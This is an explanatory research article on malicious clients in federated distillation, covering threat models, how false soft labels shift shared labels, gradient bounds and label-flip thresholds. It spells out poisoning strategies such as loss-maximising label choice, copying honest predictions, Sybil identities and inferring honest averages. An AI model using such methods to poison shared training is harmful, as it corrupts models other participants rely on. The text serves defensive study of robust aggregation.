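# Malicious clients in federated distillation with public data: the threat model and the case for worst-client accuracy

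## How clients learn from each other through predictions on public data

Federated distillation lets several parties, such as hospitals, banks or phones, train machine-learning models together without pooling their data. Each party, called a client, trains a model on its private data, runs the model on a set of examples that all clients have, and shares the predictions. The combined predictions then serve as training labels. A server usually coordinates the clients.

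Federated distillation grew out of federated learning, in which clients share their models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. McMahan and colleagues introduced the standard algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), in 2017. In each round, the server sends a model to the clients, each client trains it further on private data and returns the new parameters, and the server averages them, usually giving more weight to clients with more data. The next round starts from this average. The raw data never leave the clients, but *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) lists drawbacks of this approach: heavy traffic in every round, exposure to attacks that reconstruct private data from parameters, and lower accuracy where clients' data differ. Averaging also requires every client to use the same architecture (the same arrangement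 of layers), because otherwise their parameters do not correspond.

### Distillation and soft labels

Distillation, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described it in 2015, trains a student model to reproduce the predictions of a teacher model. If the teacher classifies images as cat, dog or ship and is given a photograph of a cat, it produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, say 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −2 for ship. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which gives 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Such a list of class probabilities, which sum to 1, is called a soft label. Unlike the ordinary label "cat", it also shows that the animal looks a little like a dog and hardly at all like a ship.

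Many systems divide the logits by a number, called the temperature, before applying softmax, so that the smaller probabilities count for more in training. *BiFedKD* (Shu, Cao and Huang, 2026) uses a temperature of 3 for classifying heartbeats. At that temperature, the same three logits give 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13.

The student's loss on the photograph is typically the cross-entropy, −Σ y_c log p_c, where y_c is the soft label's probability for class c and p_c is the student's own. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the soft label's. The formula doesn't include the true class, so training on a wrong soft label moves the student towards the wrong answer.

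### One round

In federated distillation the clients' models jointly take the teacher's place. Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, describe a typical round. Each client trains on its private, labelled data. It then computes a soft label for every example in the public dataset, a set of examples, usually unlabelled, to which all clients have access, and sends these soft labels to the server. The server combines them, one example at a time, into shared labels. Under plain averaging with M clients, the shared label for an example x is

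p(x) = (q₁(x) + q₂(x) + … + q_M(x)) / M

where qᵢ(x) is the soft label from client i. The server sends the shared labels back, every client trains on the public examples with those labels as targets, and the next round begins.

Suppose three clients label the cat photograph. One sends the soft label above, (0.72, 0.27, 0.01), and another sends (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The third has no cats in its private data and sends (0.03, 0.90, 0.07). The average is (0.45, 0.49, 0.06), so "dog" has the highest probability in the shared label, although two of the three clients ranked "cat" highest and all three followed the protocol.

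Implementations differ in the order of training. In *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019), clients train alone for an initial period before they start sharing predictions. This makes sense because a barely trained model would give the other clients poor labels. Each client then trains on its private data and the newly labelled public data together, whereas Kovalchuk and colleagues alternate between the two.

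### One model at the end, or one for each client

The round just described follows the client-model scheme, in which the shared labels go back to the clients and each client trains its own model on them. This scheme originated with FedMD (Li and Wang, 2019) and Cronus. The clients share these labels, but their private data differ and their architectures may too, so their models can differ in accuracy. Chang and colleagues note that their clients' accuracies do differ, but report the average.

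In the server-model scheme the shared labels train one central model. Roux and colleagues study a prototype of it under the name FedDistill. At the start of a round the server sends its model's parameters to the clients, which train from that starting point on their private data and return only predictions on the public dataset. The server averages the predictions, trains its own model on the public examples with the averages as labels, and sends the new parameters out. After the last round there is one model. Roux and colleagues restart the server's model from scratch in every round, because without the restart they could not reach high accuracy even with longer training. They attribute this to lasting damage from the inaccurate labels of the early rounds. (The name is not a settled one. *Optimized Federated Knowledge Distillation with Distributed Neural Architecture Search* (2026) applies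 "FedDistill" to a method in which clients exchange logits class by class. Here it always means the algorithm of Roux and colleagues.)

Clients that share one final model all get the same accuracy on a common test set, but when twenty clients each have their own model, one client's accuracy can drop by 20 percentage points while the average drops by only one. A shared model's accuracy may still differ between clients if each tests it on data like its own. *FedEMA-Distill* (Reguieg, El Kamili and Sabir, 2026), whose method maintains a central model, reports a standard deviation of roughly 15 percentage points between clients' test accuracies.

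Some recent systems combine features of the two schemes. In BiFedKD, the server trains a central model but sends back only that model's predictions, so each client still ends up with its own model. In *FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026), clients also keep separate models throughout training, but at the end they hand them to the server, which answers each new query by combining the predictions of all the models. The accuracy of these combined answers doesn't measure how well any one client's model would do by itself.

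### Why clients would share predictions

One advantage of sharing predictions is that the upload size doesn't depend on the size of the model. It equals the number of public examples times the number of classes times the bits per number. Shu and colleagues use 1,000 public heartbeat recordings, five classes and 32-bit numbers, which works out to 20 kilobytes per client per round, or one megabyte over their 50 rounds. Uploading a model with ten million 32-bit parameters would take 40 megabytes per client each round.

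The advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows. Achanta and Reed (2026) calculate in *TallyTrain* that with 100 classes a soft label takes 400 bytes per example. Their own method sends only the number of the top class, which fits in one byte. In a language model every vocabulary entry is a class, so the uploads are no longer small. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) puts the upload at 98.2 MiB per client per round for GPT-2's vocabulary and 2,048 public examples, even at 8 bits per number. The server-model scheme also reduces only the upload, because the server still sends out the full model, as Reguieg and colleagues acknowledge.

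Sharing predictions also lets clients choose their own architectures, provided they agree on the list of classes. Chang and colleagues tested this on a dataset of shopping records. Sixteen clients with four different architectures averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 88.4% to 89.6% when all sixteen used the same one. Clients with a very simple network averaged 78.1% in a mixed group of sixteen that included stronger networks, against 70.1% in a group of four that all used the simple network. The larger group also held more data, however, so this gain cannot be attributed entirely to the mixture of architectures.

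Sharing predictions instead of parameters also reveals less about a client's private data. Chang and colleagues measured this with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was part of that data and would be right half the time by chance. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker was right 79.9% of the time when clients shared parameters and 57.0% when they shared predictions, so predictions still leak some information.

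Clients give up some accuracy for these advantages. In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, with every client honest, average accuracy was 66.8% for training alone, 80.1% for Cronus and 88.4% for FedAvg. A typical client had good reason to join, but we cannot tell from an average whether every client did.

### What the public dataset must provide

The public examples have to resemble the clients' own data and cover the classes the clients want to learn. Kovalchuk and colleagues assume that the public data includes all classes, while Roux and colleagues make the stronger assumption that public and private data come from the same distribution. The public examples don't need labels, and the survey *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out that this makes them much easier to collect.

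Finding a suitable public dataset can still be hard. For CIFAR-10, Roux and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled images from STL-10. For CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, they tried a shrunken version of ImageNet and an extended version of CIFAR-100 with 30,000 images. Neither gave good accuracy, which they attribute to a probable mismatch between the public images and the task. They then used the CIFAR-100 training images as both the private and the public data, which they concede is unrealistic. Their CIFAR-100 results therefore apply to the case where the public data fits the task as well as it could.

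The survey proposes CIFAR-10 as a public dataset for CIFAR-100. Roux and colleagues did not test that pairing, but they failed with an extension of CIFAR-100 itself, which is a reason to doubt that a loosely related dataset will work. *Data-Free Continual Learning of Server Models in Model-Heterogeneous Cloud-Device Collaboration* (2025) argues more generally that most methods rely on a public dataset close to the target task, which strict privacy constraints often make unavailable.

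Without labels, however, the server cannot check clients' predictions against correct answers. Ye and colleagues stress that it therefore cannot correct biased predictions. It also has no direct way to recognise predictions that a client has falsified, though it can compare clients' predictions with one another.

### Heterogeneity

Honest clients rarely hold similar data, which makes them harder to compare with one another. Differences between clients' private data are called heterogeneity, and the most important kind here is in how many examples of each class a client has. Ye and colleagues divide each client's classes into majority classes with many examples, minority classes with few, and missing classes with none. A model trained on such data is biased towards its majority classes, and its prediction on a missing class can be confident but badly wrong. This happened to the client without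 cats in the example above, and plain averaging gave its prediction the same weight as the two informed ones.

Achanta and Reed trained ten clients on a labelled public dataset and skewed shares of CIFAR-100. Adding averaged soft labels to the true public labels lowered accuracy by 0.22 percentage points, so exchanging predictions did not help. In a harder test by Ye and colleagues, each client had data from only one of ten classes. Existing methods fell to nearly random accuracy, while FedCC, which lets a client answer "unknown", reached 67.3%.

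Researchers usually create heterogeneity artificially by dividing a standard benchmark among simulated clients. They draw each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The Dirichlet concentration parameter sets the skew. With ten classes, a class's share of a client's data averages 10% at any concentration. At a concentration of 100, the standard deviation of that share is about 1 percentage point, so the clients have nearly the same class proportions. At 0.1, it is about 21 points, and a few classes make up most of each client's data.

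Reguieg and colleagues give the resulting statistics for a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1:

| Dataset | Classes in total | Largest class's share of the data, median client | Same share, client at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 90% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 67% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20% | 31% |

At least by this measure, a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1 is thus a much more severe test on a task with four classes than on one with a hundred, so results at that setting are not directly comparable across datasets.

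Roux and colleagues excluded heterogeneity by splitting each dataset evenly among clients that all draw from the same distribution, reasoning that differences in data cause serious problems even without an attack. In their experiments with malicious clients, the honest clients' predictions should therefore largely agree. The experiments include no honest client with unusual data, whose predictions might be mistaken for an attacker's.

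## What a malicious client is assumed able to do

An experiment with malicious clients starts from a threat model, a list of what those clients can do and know. The results depend heavily on this list, because an attack may succeed only by using information that no real attacker would have, and a defence may work only because the experimenters tested it against a weak attacker.

Roux and colleagues set out an unusually explicit threat model for federated distillation. They call malicious clients Byzantine, a distributed computing term for components that may fail in any way. Fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. These clients may send any soft label for any public example, see all the honest clients' predictions before sending their own, and may collude. Every client keeps the same identity throughout, and private and public data come from the same distribution. Roux and colleagues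 also implicitly assume that the server follows the protocol and that nobody has tampered with the public dataset.

### How many clients are malicious

Nearly all work in the field requires α, the fraction of clients that are Byzantine, to be below one half. Suppose ten of twenty clients label a photograph "cat" and the other ten label it "dog". The server has no correct label and no client it trusts in advance, so the predictions alone give it no reason to prefer either group. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) caps the attacker's share at 50% because tampering becomes straightforward beyond that.

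One half is therefore the most that a defence could hope to withstand, not an estimate of how many clients will be malicious. Some papers run stress tests near this limit. Roux and colleagues use nine Byzantine clients out of twenty in their main tests. Chang and colleagues go closer still, testing each combination rule with the largest number of attackers for which it is claimed to work. For their own rule, that means 15 attackers alongside 16 honest clients. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, use milder shares, 10% to 30% of fifty clients. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, point out that even 20% means 200,000 compromised devices in a system with a million participants.

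The same α can also describe different experiments. Chang and colleagues keep 16 honest clients and add attackers. Roux and colleagues divide a fixed training set among 20 clients, so when nine are Byzantine, the honest clients hold only 11/20 of the private data. Some of the accuracy lost relative to an all-honest run may therefore come from missing data rather than false predictions.

A limit on α across all clients doesn't guarantee the same limit in every round. When the clients are phones, usually only a small subset takes part in each round. If 20% of a large population is Byzantine and the server picks ten clients at random, at least five of the ten will be Byzantine in about 3% of rounds. Roux and colleagues avoid this problem because all twenty of their clients take part in every round.

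### What a malicious client may send

A Byzantine client may send any point of the probability simplex, the set of all possible soft labels. It can label a photograph of a cat as a ship with probability 1, but it cannot send a probability above 1. Under plain averaging with twenty clients, one client can therefore change a class's probability in the shared label by at most 0.05. There is no such limit when clients share parameters. Roux and colleagues show that one client who knows the others' parameters can then set the average to any value.

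This assumption is realistic because the server can check the format of what it receives and reject anything else. Not every system does this. In the system Yu and colleagues study, clients share logits, the raw scores before softmax, which have no upper limit, and part of the attack is to make the false logits larger. Tang and colleagues compare their attack with a simpler one that sets every value to zero. A server that accepts only soft labels would reject a list of zeros, because it doesn't sum to 1.

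TallyTrain, the method of Achanta and Reed, uses a narrower format in which each client sends only its top class for each example. A Byzantine client can therefore send a wrong class but not a false confidence score.

### What malicious clients know and how they coordinate

The least realistic of these assumptions is probably that Byzantine clients see each honest client's predictions before sending their own. If clients encrypt their predictions in transit, an attacker would have to break into the server or the honest clients to read them. Roux and colleagues take the assumption from earlier work on parameter sharing, where it is common. One of their attacks also uses a pretrained model to find which classes are similar, which they admit is unrealistic but use to find out how strong such an attack could get.

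Other researchers assume the attacker has less information. In the threat model of Chang and colleagues, the attacker doesn't see honest predictions but has data from the same distribution as the honest clients' data, so it can train its own models to estimate what honest clients will send. The attacker of Yu and colleagues knows nothing about the honest clients, but knows the public dataset and the rule by which the server combines predictions. Tang and colleagues assume even less, with each attacker rearranging its own model's outputs without using anyone else's. Those outputs are for the client's own private examples, so the setting differs from distillation on a public dataset. *FedThief* (2025), a paper on parameter sharing, supports assuming less, on the grounds that real attackers typically know neither the server's rule nor what honest clients have sent.

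The difference between these attackers is smaller than it looks, however, because the protocol itself gives information away. In the client-model scheme, every client receives the shared labels. Suppose that the server uses plain averaging, that there are M clients in all, and that m colluding Byzantine clients know what they themselves sent. Once they receive the shared label p(x), they can compute the honest clients' average for that example exactly:

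honest average = (M · p(x) − sum of the m Byzantine predictions) / (M − m)

If nine of twenty clients are Byzantine and all nine gave "cat" a probability of 0, they can calculate from a shared label of 0.50 for "cat" that the eleven honest clients gave it 10/11, or about 0.91, on average. The attackers learn only this average, and they learn it one round late. But one of the two main attacks of Roux and colleagues needs only the honest average, and the previous round's average may be a good substitute for the current one once the models have stopped changing much. In the server-model scheme, the attackers receive the server's model and can run it on the public examples.

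TallyTrain doesn't need a server. Every client can send its top class for each example directly to all the others, so a client that waits until last sees the others' choices before making its own. The strong assumption of Roux and colleagues therefore nearly holds in this arrangement, except that the client sees only the others' top classes, not their probabilities.

Whether malicious clients could realistically collude is a separate question. Mouri and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls hundreds of thousands of phones would have to synchronise them through a central point that defenders can detect and shut down. They consider collusion even less likely among organisations such as hospitals, because the attacker would have to breach several well-monitored networks. This argument is convincing for an outside attacker, but less so for organisations that are themselves dishonest,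 because they can agree by telephone on what to send.

Coordination is also easier in federated distillation than in the parameter-sharing systems that Mouri and colleagues study, because all clients label the same examples. Malware could carry a list of false labels for the whole public dataset, and every infected client would send the same list without contacting the others. Mouri and colleagues would still class these clients as non-collusive, because they exchange nothing while preparing their messages. So even if attackers don't communicate, we can't assume that their false predictions will cancel out.

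| Work | Byzantine share | Knowledge of honest predictions | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roux and colleagues | Below one half; 9 of 20 in the main tests | All of them, before sending | Allowed |
| Chang and colleagues | Just below each rule's limit, up to 15 alongside 16 honest clients | Estimated from similar data | One adversary controls all attackers |
| Yu and colleagues | At most one half | None, but the public dataset and the server's rule are known | One attacker controls all malicious clients |
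| Tang and colleagues | 10% to 30% of 50 | None | Not specified, but all apply the same transformation |

### Fixed identities

Roux and colleagues assume that the server can always tell which client sent which predictions, so it can keep a record of each client's behavior over the rounds. This assumption excludes an attacker who returns under a new name after being caught, or who joins under many names at once (a Sybil attack).

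An attacker who can register many clients undermines the limit on α, which counts identities rather than people. Roux and colleagues mention the artist Simon Weckert, who walked around Berlin with 99 smartphones that Google Maps counted as 99 drivers. This made it show a traffic jam that did not exist and reroute cars. In a federation with H honest clients, an attacker who wants a share α must add αH/(1 − α) fake ones. With eleven honest clients, nine fakes are enough for 45%.

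Mouri and colleagues note that an attacker can cheaply create fake clients with emulators, but that identity checks may expose them. Assuming fixed identities is therefore reasonable for a consortium of banks under contract but doubtful for an app that anyone can install.

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption in another way. It studies how a server should combine the answers of models that are already trained. Any group of fewer than half the clients may be corrupted on each query, and the group may change between queries, so the server can't use a client's good record to judge its next answer. The total number of clients is fixed, so this doesn't cover Sybil attacks.

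### An honest server and clean public data

A dishonest server would not need malicious clients, because it could throw away all the predictions and send out its own labels, or send false labels to one client and correct ones to the rest. The limit on α does not prevent this. Chang and colleagues do consider a server that tries to learn about clients' private data, but their poisoning attacks come from clients. Achanta and Reed likewise assume an "honest-but-curious" adversary, which follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can.

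TallyTrain allows clients to exchange predictions directly, without a server. This lets a malicious client send different predictions to different clients. Achanta and Reed show that training without a server proceeds exactly as it does with one, but their argument assumes that each client sends the same votes to everyone.

An attacker who can change the public dataset may not need to falsify any predictions. If it removed most of the photographs of ships, for example, clients with no ships in their private data would have little chance to learn about them from the others, even though every label they received was honest. The assumption that the public dataset is clean is plausible when the clients take a well-known dataset from a trusted source and verify that they all have the same copy. It is weaker when they collect public examples from the open web or accept contributions from one another.

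### One distribution for everyone

Roux and colleagues depart from their assumption of a single distribution when they use STL-10 images as public data for CIFAR-10. With all clients honest, they still reached 87.7% accuracy. Achanta and Reed used the same pair of datasets with ten clients whose private data were skewed, and their clients averaged only 48.2%, compared with 47.8% when they trained alone. The two methods differ in several respects, so we can't attribute the whole gap to heterogeneity. But the comparison suggests that public data that work well for similar clients may be of little use to dissimilar ones.

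In another experiment, Achanta and Reed had clients learn CIFAR-10 using CIFAR-100 images as the public dataset. Accuracy rose to about 50% and then fell to about 25%, although every client was honest. They attribute the collapse to clients reinforcing one another's mistakes. When the data cannot be assumed to come from a single distribution, a fall in accuracy is therefore not by itself evidence of an attack.

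Heterogeneity makes honest predictions harder for an attacker to estimate, since its own data are no longer a good guide to everybody else's. But as Roux and colleagues acknowledge, the more clients' data differ, the harder it is to tell a malicious contribution from one based on dissimilar but valuable data. Dhasade and colleagues, who allow each client its own data distribution, find that corrupted predictions are more dangerous when honest clients disagree with one another or when the two leading classes are close.

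Whether malicious clients can change the result of a vote depends on how far the honest clients agree, as well as on how many clients are malicious. Achanta and Reed argue, informally and without testing an attack, that choosing the class with the most votes in TallyTrain tolerates malicious clients as long as they are fewer than half and the honest majority agrees. Suppose four of ten clients are malicious. If all six honest clients vote "cat", "cat" wins by six votes to four. If four of them vote "cat" and two vote "dog", the malicious clients can also vote "dog" and make it win by six to four. Even in the first case, the clients train on the whole tally, so the false class still makes up 40% of the target.

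### Bad predictions without malice

An honest client follows the protocol, while a Byzantine client may do anything the format allows. Neither definition depends on intent, so calling a Byzantine client "malicious" is slightly misleading. The distinction matters because several other kinds of client can also send bad predictions.

A faulty client departs from the protocol by accident. Its software might number the classes in the wrong order and report the probability of "dog" under "cat", just as a malicious client might do on purpose. Roux and colleagues note that research on Byzantine clients is often motivated by network errors and bugs, and Dhasade and colleagues also have failures in mind. A system that withstands a given number of Byzantine clients, whatever they do, also withstands that many faulty ones. But a system that withstands faulty clients may not withstand Byzantine ones,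 because a Byzantine client can study the other clients' predictions and adapt to them.

A client with noisy labels, such as a hospital whose records contain wrong diagnoses, is honest because it trains as the protocol prescribes and reports what its model predicts. Chang and colleagues test an attack that looks similar from outside, in which malicious clients all switch the labels in their private data in the same way before training. Those clients are Byzantine because the protocol calls for their real data, even though they carry out every later step correctly.

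A free-rider wants the shared labels without doing the work. It might send random predictions, or send back the labels it received in the previous round. This breaks the protocol, so the free-rider counts as Byzantine, but it still wants the shared labels to be good. The attackers in *FedThief* are also self-interested, but they try to end up with a better model than the one everybody shares, so they benefit when the others do badly.

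An honest client with rare data may be the hardest to classify as honest or malicious. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, its predictions will differ from everyone else's on the cases where it alone is well informed. The same hospital may be confidently wrong about diseases it never treats, so an extreme prediction doesn't prove that a client is malicious.

### Two identical predictions

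The client in the earlier example that has no cats in its private data gives a photograph of a cat the soft label (0.03, 0.90, 0.07) for cat, dog and ship. Suppose a fourth client joins and sends the same label because it wants the others to mistake cats for dogs. The client without cat data is honest and the fourth client is Byzantine, because they arrived at the label in different ways, but nobody can tell that from the label alone.

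The case is plausible. Roux and colleagues make their attacks harder to detect by restricting Byzantine clients to mixtures of the honest clients' predictions. They prove that, under this restriction, the most damaging choice is always an exact copy of one honest client's prediction. A rule that uses only the predictions for this photograph cannot keep the honest original and discard the copy.

A single copy also has the same effect on the shared label as a second honest client without cats would. With all four clients, the average becomes about (0.35, 0.59, 0.06), so "dog" now has a clear lead. Copying becomes dangerous when many clients copy the same one. If nine Byzantine clients in a group of twenty copy one unusual client, its prediction makes up half of the average instead of one twentieth.

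A server can do better if it compares each client's predictions over many examples and rounds. An attacker that copies the most damaging honest client for each photograph submits a mix of predictions that no single model would plausibly make, while the honest client whose data has no cats will still make sensible predictions about dogs and ships. This comparison doesn't help against an attacker that copies the same client every time.

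In a simulation, researchers choose which clients are Byzantine, so they can exclude those clients and measure worst-client accuracy among the honest ones exactly. The operator of a real federation doesn't know which clients are Byzantine, and so can only estimate it.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to lower accuracy for everyone, cause errors on one class, or harm one participant. Most research is on the first kind of attack, called an untargeted or availability attack. In Chang and colleagues' work the attacker aims to damage accuracy indiscriminately, and in Yu and colleagues' work it aims to maximise the resulting model's error rate. Roux and colleagues' attackers push the shared labels as far as possible from the honest clients' average. If such an attack works, average accuracy falls, so measuring it is a reasonable way to detect the attack.

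In a targeted attack, the attacker wants errors on one class. For example, a fraudster might need banks to accept one type of transaction. The attack succeeds best if the model continues to work on everything else. A backdoor is a related technique in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a mark chosen by the attacker. Mouri and colleagues regard untargeted attacks as the more severe threat because they can make a model useless, though users can easily notice this and stop relying on the model.

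Average accuracy hides a targeted attack because it weights each class by its frequency. If a test set has ten equally common classes and accuracy on one of them falls from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 5 percentage points. With a hundred classes, it falls by half a point, which equals the standard deviation between repeated runs that Roux and colleagues report for CIFAR-100 with no attackers. But a client with 90% of its own data in the affected class loses 45 points on data like its own.

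Harming one participant, such as a business rival, is harder. The server sends the same shared labels to everyone, so a malicious client cannot send false labels to its victim alone. But it can falsify predictions on classes that are missing from the victim's private data. The victim can learn those classes only from the shared labels, while other clients may have correctly labelled examples of their own that can counteract the false ones. This follows from how the client-model scheme works, but the experiments of Roux, Chang, Yu, Tang and their colleagues do not test it. In the server-model scheme, all clients receive the same model, so the attacker could harm the victim more than the others only by lowering the model's accuracy on a class that matters more to the victim.

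If the attack works, averaging over clients hides it, just as averaging over classes hides a targeted attack. In the earlier example of twenty clients, the average falls by only one point when one client loses 20. If each of the others gained just over a point, the average would not fall at all.

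## How false predictions change the shared labels

Under plain averaging, Byzantine clients contribute a fixed share of every shared label. Roux and colleagues write the label as a sum of an honest part and a Byzantine part:

p(x) = (1 − α) · h(x) + α · b(x)

Here h(x) is the honest clients' average soft label for the public example x, and b(x) is the Byzantine clients' average. Suppose eleven honest clients give a photograph of a cat an average of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) for cat, dog and ship, while nine Byzantine clients all send (0, 0, 1). With α = 0.45, the shared label is (0.385, 0.1375, 0.4775), so "ship" has the highest probability.

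The false predictions affect the shared labels only through their average, b(x). If three of the nine attackers named each class, b(x) would be one third for every class and "cat" would still have the highest value, 0.535. Attackers therefore do the most damage when they agree. They can also choose b(x) separately for each public example, so they can send false predictions for ships and honest ones for everything else.

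### Why one client can take over parameters but not soft labels

The same split applies in FedAvg, but a single client there can set the average to any value. With N clients, the attacker sends N times the value it wants, minus the sum of what the others sent. If nineteen honest clients' values for one parameter add up to 9.5 and the attacker wants an average of 10, it sends 20 × 10 − 9.5 = 190.5.

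Roux and colleagues compared FedAvg and FedDistill on CINIC-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. FedAvg collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise in place of their parameters, while FedDistill lost only a little accuracy when 45% of clients sent random labels. They attribute the difference to the fact that soft labels are bounded and affect the model only through the labels it trains on. However, the two attacks aren't equally severe, because noise can be arbitrarily large and random labels are among the weakest things an attacker can send. With the same 45% of clients malicious, better-chosen labels lowered FedDistill's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

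The limit also disappears if the server averages raw logits. *SVAFD* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines what clients share as raw, unnormalised predictions. Suppose nineteen honest clients average (2, 1, −2) for cat, dog and ship on an image of a cat, and one attacker sends (0, 0, 1000). The average of all twenty is (1.9, 0.95, 48.1), which softmax turns into near-certainty that the image shows a ship. One client in twenty has decided the label, just as it could have decided a parameter. A server can restore the limit by applying softmax to each client's logits before averaging them.

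### A bound on the gradient

A false label does harm only when a model trains on it. In gradient descent, each training step uses the gradient of the loss to move the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Roux and colleagues prove a limit on how much Byzantine clients can alter the gradient.

The proof starts from the fact that, for cross-entropy with softmax, the gradient with respect to the logits is the model's prediction minus the target label. If the model predicts (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the target is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the difference is (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05), so training raises the logit for "cat" and lowers the other two. Multiplying this difference by the Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each logit responds to each parameter, gives the gradient with respect to the parameters. The Jacobian doesn't depend on the target.

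Replacing the honest label h with the shared label p therefore changes the gradient by the Jacobian times (h − p). By the decomposition, h − p equals α(h − b), which gives

change in gradient ≤ C · α · ‖h − b‖ ≤ √2 · C · α

where ‖h − b‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two labels and C is a limit on the size of the Jacobian. The √2 is the greatest possible distance between two soft labels, which occurs when each puts probability 1 on a different class. A similar argument works for squared error, another common loss.

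Parameter averaging has no such limit. But the bound is hard to turn into a prediction, because C depends on the model's current parameters and on the public examples, and the theorem gives no value for it. In a network with millions of parameters, C could be large enough to make the bound useless in practice. C also changes as the model trains, so a single value for a whole training run has to cover every model along the way. For a given C, the bound on the disturbance to the gradient is proportional to α, so it is nine times as large for nine attackers as for one.

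In the client-model scheme, the same calculation applies to the part of each client's training that uses the shared labels. Each client has its own C, since its parameters and possibly its architecture differ from the others'. The gradient from its private data is computed without the false labels, although it may be small for classes that are rare in that data.

### Why a small gradient doesn't guarantee accuracy

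Roux and colleagues use the gradient bound to show that if the server trains on the shared labels until it reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the gradient computed there with the honest labels is at most √2 · C · α. Under a standard smoothness assumption, they also show that at some point in a run of T steps, the squared gradient on the honest labels is at most a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T plus 2α²C², which longer training does not reduce.

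They conclude that the server ends up near a solution it could have reached with honest labels alone. The theorem shows only that the honest gradient is small at that point, not that a good model is nearby. A network can have a gradient of exactly zero and still be useless. For example, many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero for all public images, the network gives every image the same soft label. If that label equals the average of the honest labels, the gradient is zero, yet with ten equally common classes the network's accuracy is only 10%. Training rarely ends in such a state, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

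A model can fit its labels well and still lose accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the top class. An honest label of (0.52, 0.48) and a shared label of (0.48, 0.52) are almost the same distance from any prediction, but a model that reproduces the shared label gets the example wrong.

The bound on the gradient error is also an average over the public dataset. Suppose attackers falsify their predictions only for photographs of ships, which are a tenth of the examples, and send the honest average for the rest. The bound is then about a tenth of its usual size, even though the attackers may have changed the top class in the shared label for every ship.

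Finally, the theorem takes the honest predictions of one round as given. In FedDistill, the honest clients start the next round from the server's model, so false labels in one round can make honest predictions worse in the next. A bound that compares the shared labels with these worse predictions doesn't count the damage attackers did in earlier rounds. The server restarts its own model in every round, and the clients train again on correct private labels before they predict, which limits how much damage accumulates. Roux and colleagues don't measure how much carries over.

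### When the top class changes

The decomposition also shows when an attack changes the top class of a shared label. The derivation below is simple algebra and isn't in the paper by Roux and colleagues.

Let the honest clients' top class have average probability h₁ and let a rival class have h₂, so that the margin is h₁ − h₂. If all Byzantine clients put probability 1 on the rival, the top class ends up with (1 − α)h₁ and the rival with (1 − α)h₂ + α. The rival overtakes the top class when

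(1 − α)(h₁ − h₂) < α, or margin < α / (1 − α)

The threshold α/(1 − α) is the number of Byzantine clients divided by the number of honest ones. With nine Byzantine clients and eleven honest ones, it is 9/11.

| Byzantine share α | The label flips if the margin is below | No rival can win if the top class has more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
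| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The last column covers the worst case, in which a single rival class has all the probability not given to the top class. At α = 0.1, the top class stays on top if the honest average is moderately confident. At α = 0.45, the honest clients must give it an average probability above 0.91 to guarantee that it stays on top. The threshold rises faster than α because the total number of clients is fixed, so each additional attacker also replaces an honest client.

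A single attacker can flip a label only when the honest clients are nearly undecided. *FedTKD*, which proposes a way to filter out malicious clients, gives an example in which one false prediction changes the averaged label for a dog to "cat". With three clients, including the attacker, this works if the honest clients favor "dog" over "cat" by an average of less than one half. With twenty, that margin must be below 1/19, or about 0.05. Small margins are most likely for classes that few clients hold, so an attack may flip the labels of rare classes without changing those of common ones.

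The runner-up is the easiest class to promote because it trails the top class by the smallest margin. Suppose the honest average is (0.85, 0.14, 0.01) for cat, dog and ship, and α is 0.45. If the attackers predict "dog", the margin is 0.71, below the threshold of 0.82, and "dog" wins by about 0.53 to 0.47. If they predict "ship", the margin is 0.84, above the threshold, and "cat" stays just ahead.

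The threshold assumes that the attackers put all their probability on the rival. If their average prediction favors the rival over the honest top class by only d, the label flips when the margin is below d · α/(1 − α). Attackers who send more moderate predictions, perhaps to avoid attention, therefore flip fewer labels.

A flipped label does not necessarily make a client's model wrong. A network trained on thousands of images may be unaffected by scattered errors, and the client may have correct private labels for the class in question. An attack can also do harm without flipping a label. If it reduces the margin on a cat photograph from 0.60 to 0.05, "cat" is still the top class, but the label gives a model trained on it little basis for predicting "cat" over the rival class on a similar photograph.

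### Three ways to choose a false label

Roux and colleagues test three attacks that differ only in which class the Byzantine clients predict. In each attack, all Byzantine clients assign probability 1 to the same class for a given public example.

In random label flipping, the attackers name a random class for each example. In the loss-maximisation attack, they name the class to which the honest clients, on average, give the lowest probability. Roux and colleagues prove that this choice maximises the loss between the shared label and the honest average. Adding probability to a class lowers that class's term in the loss, so the attackers add it where the honest clients put the least. For an honest average of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and α = 0.45, the cross-entropy is 1.20 if the attackers name "ship" and 0.98 if they name "dog".

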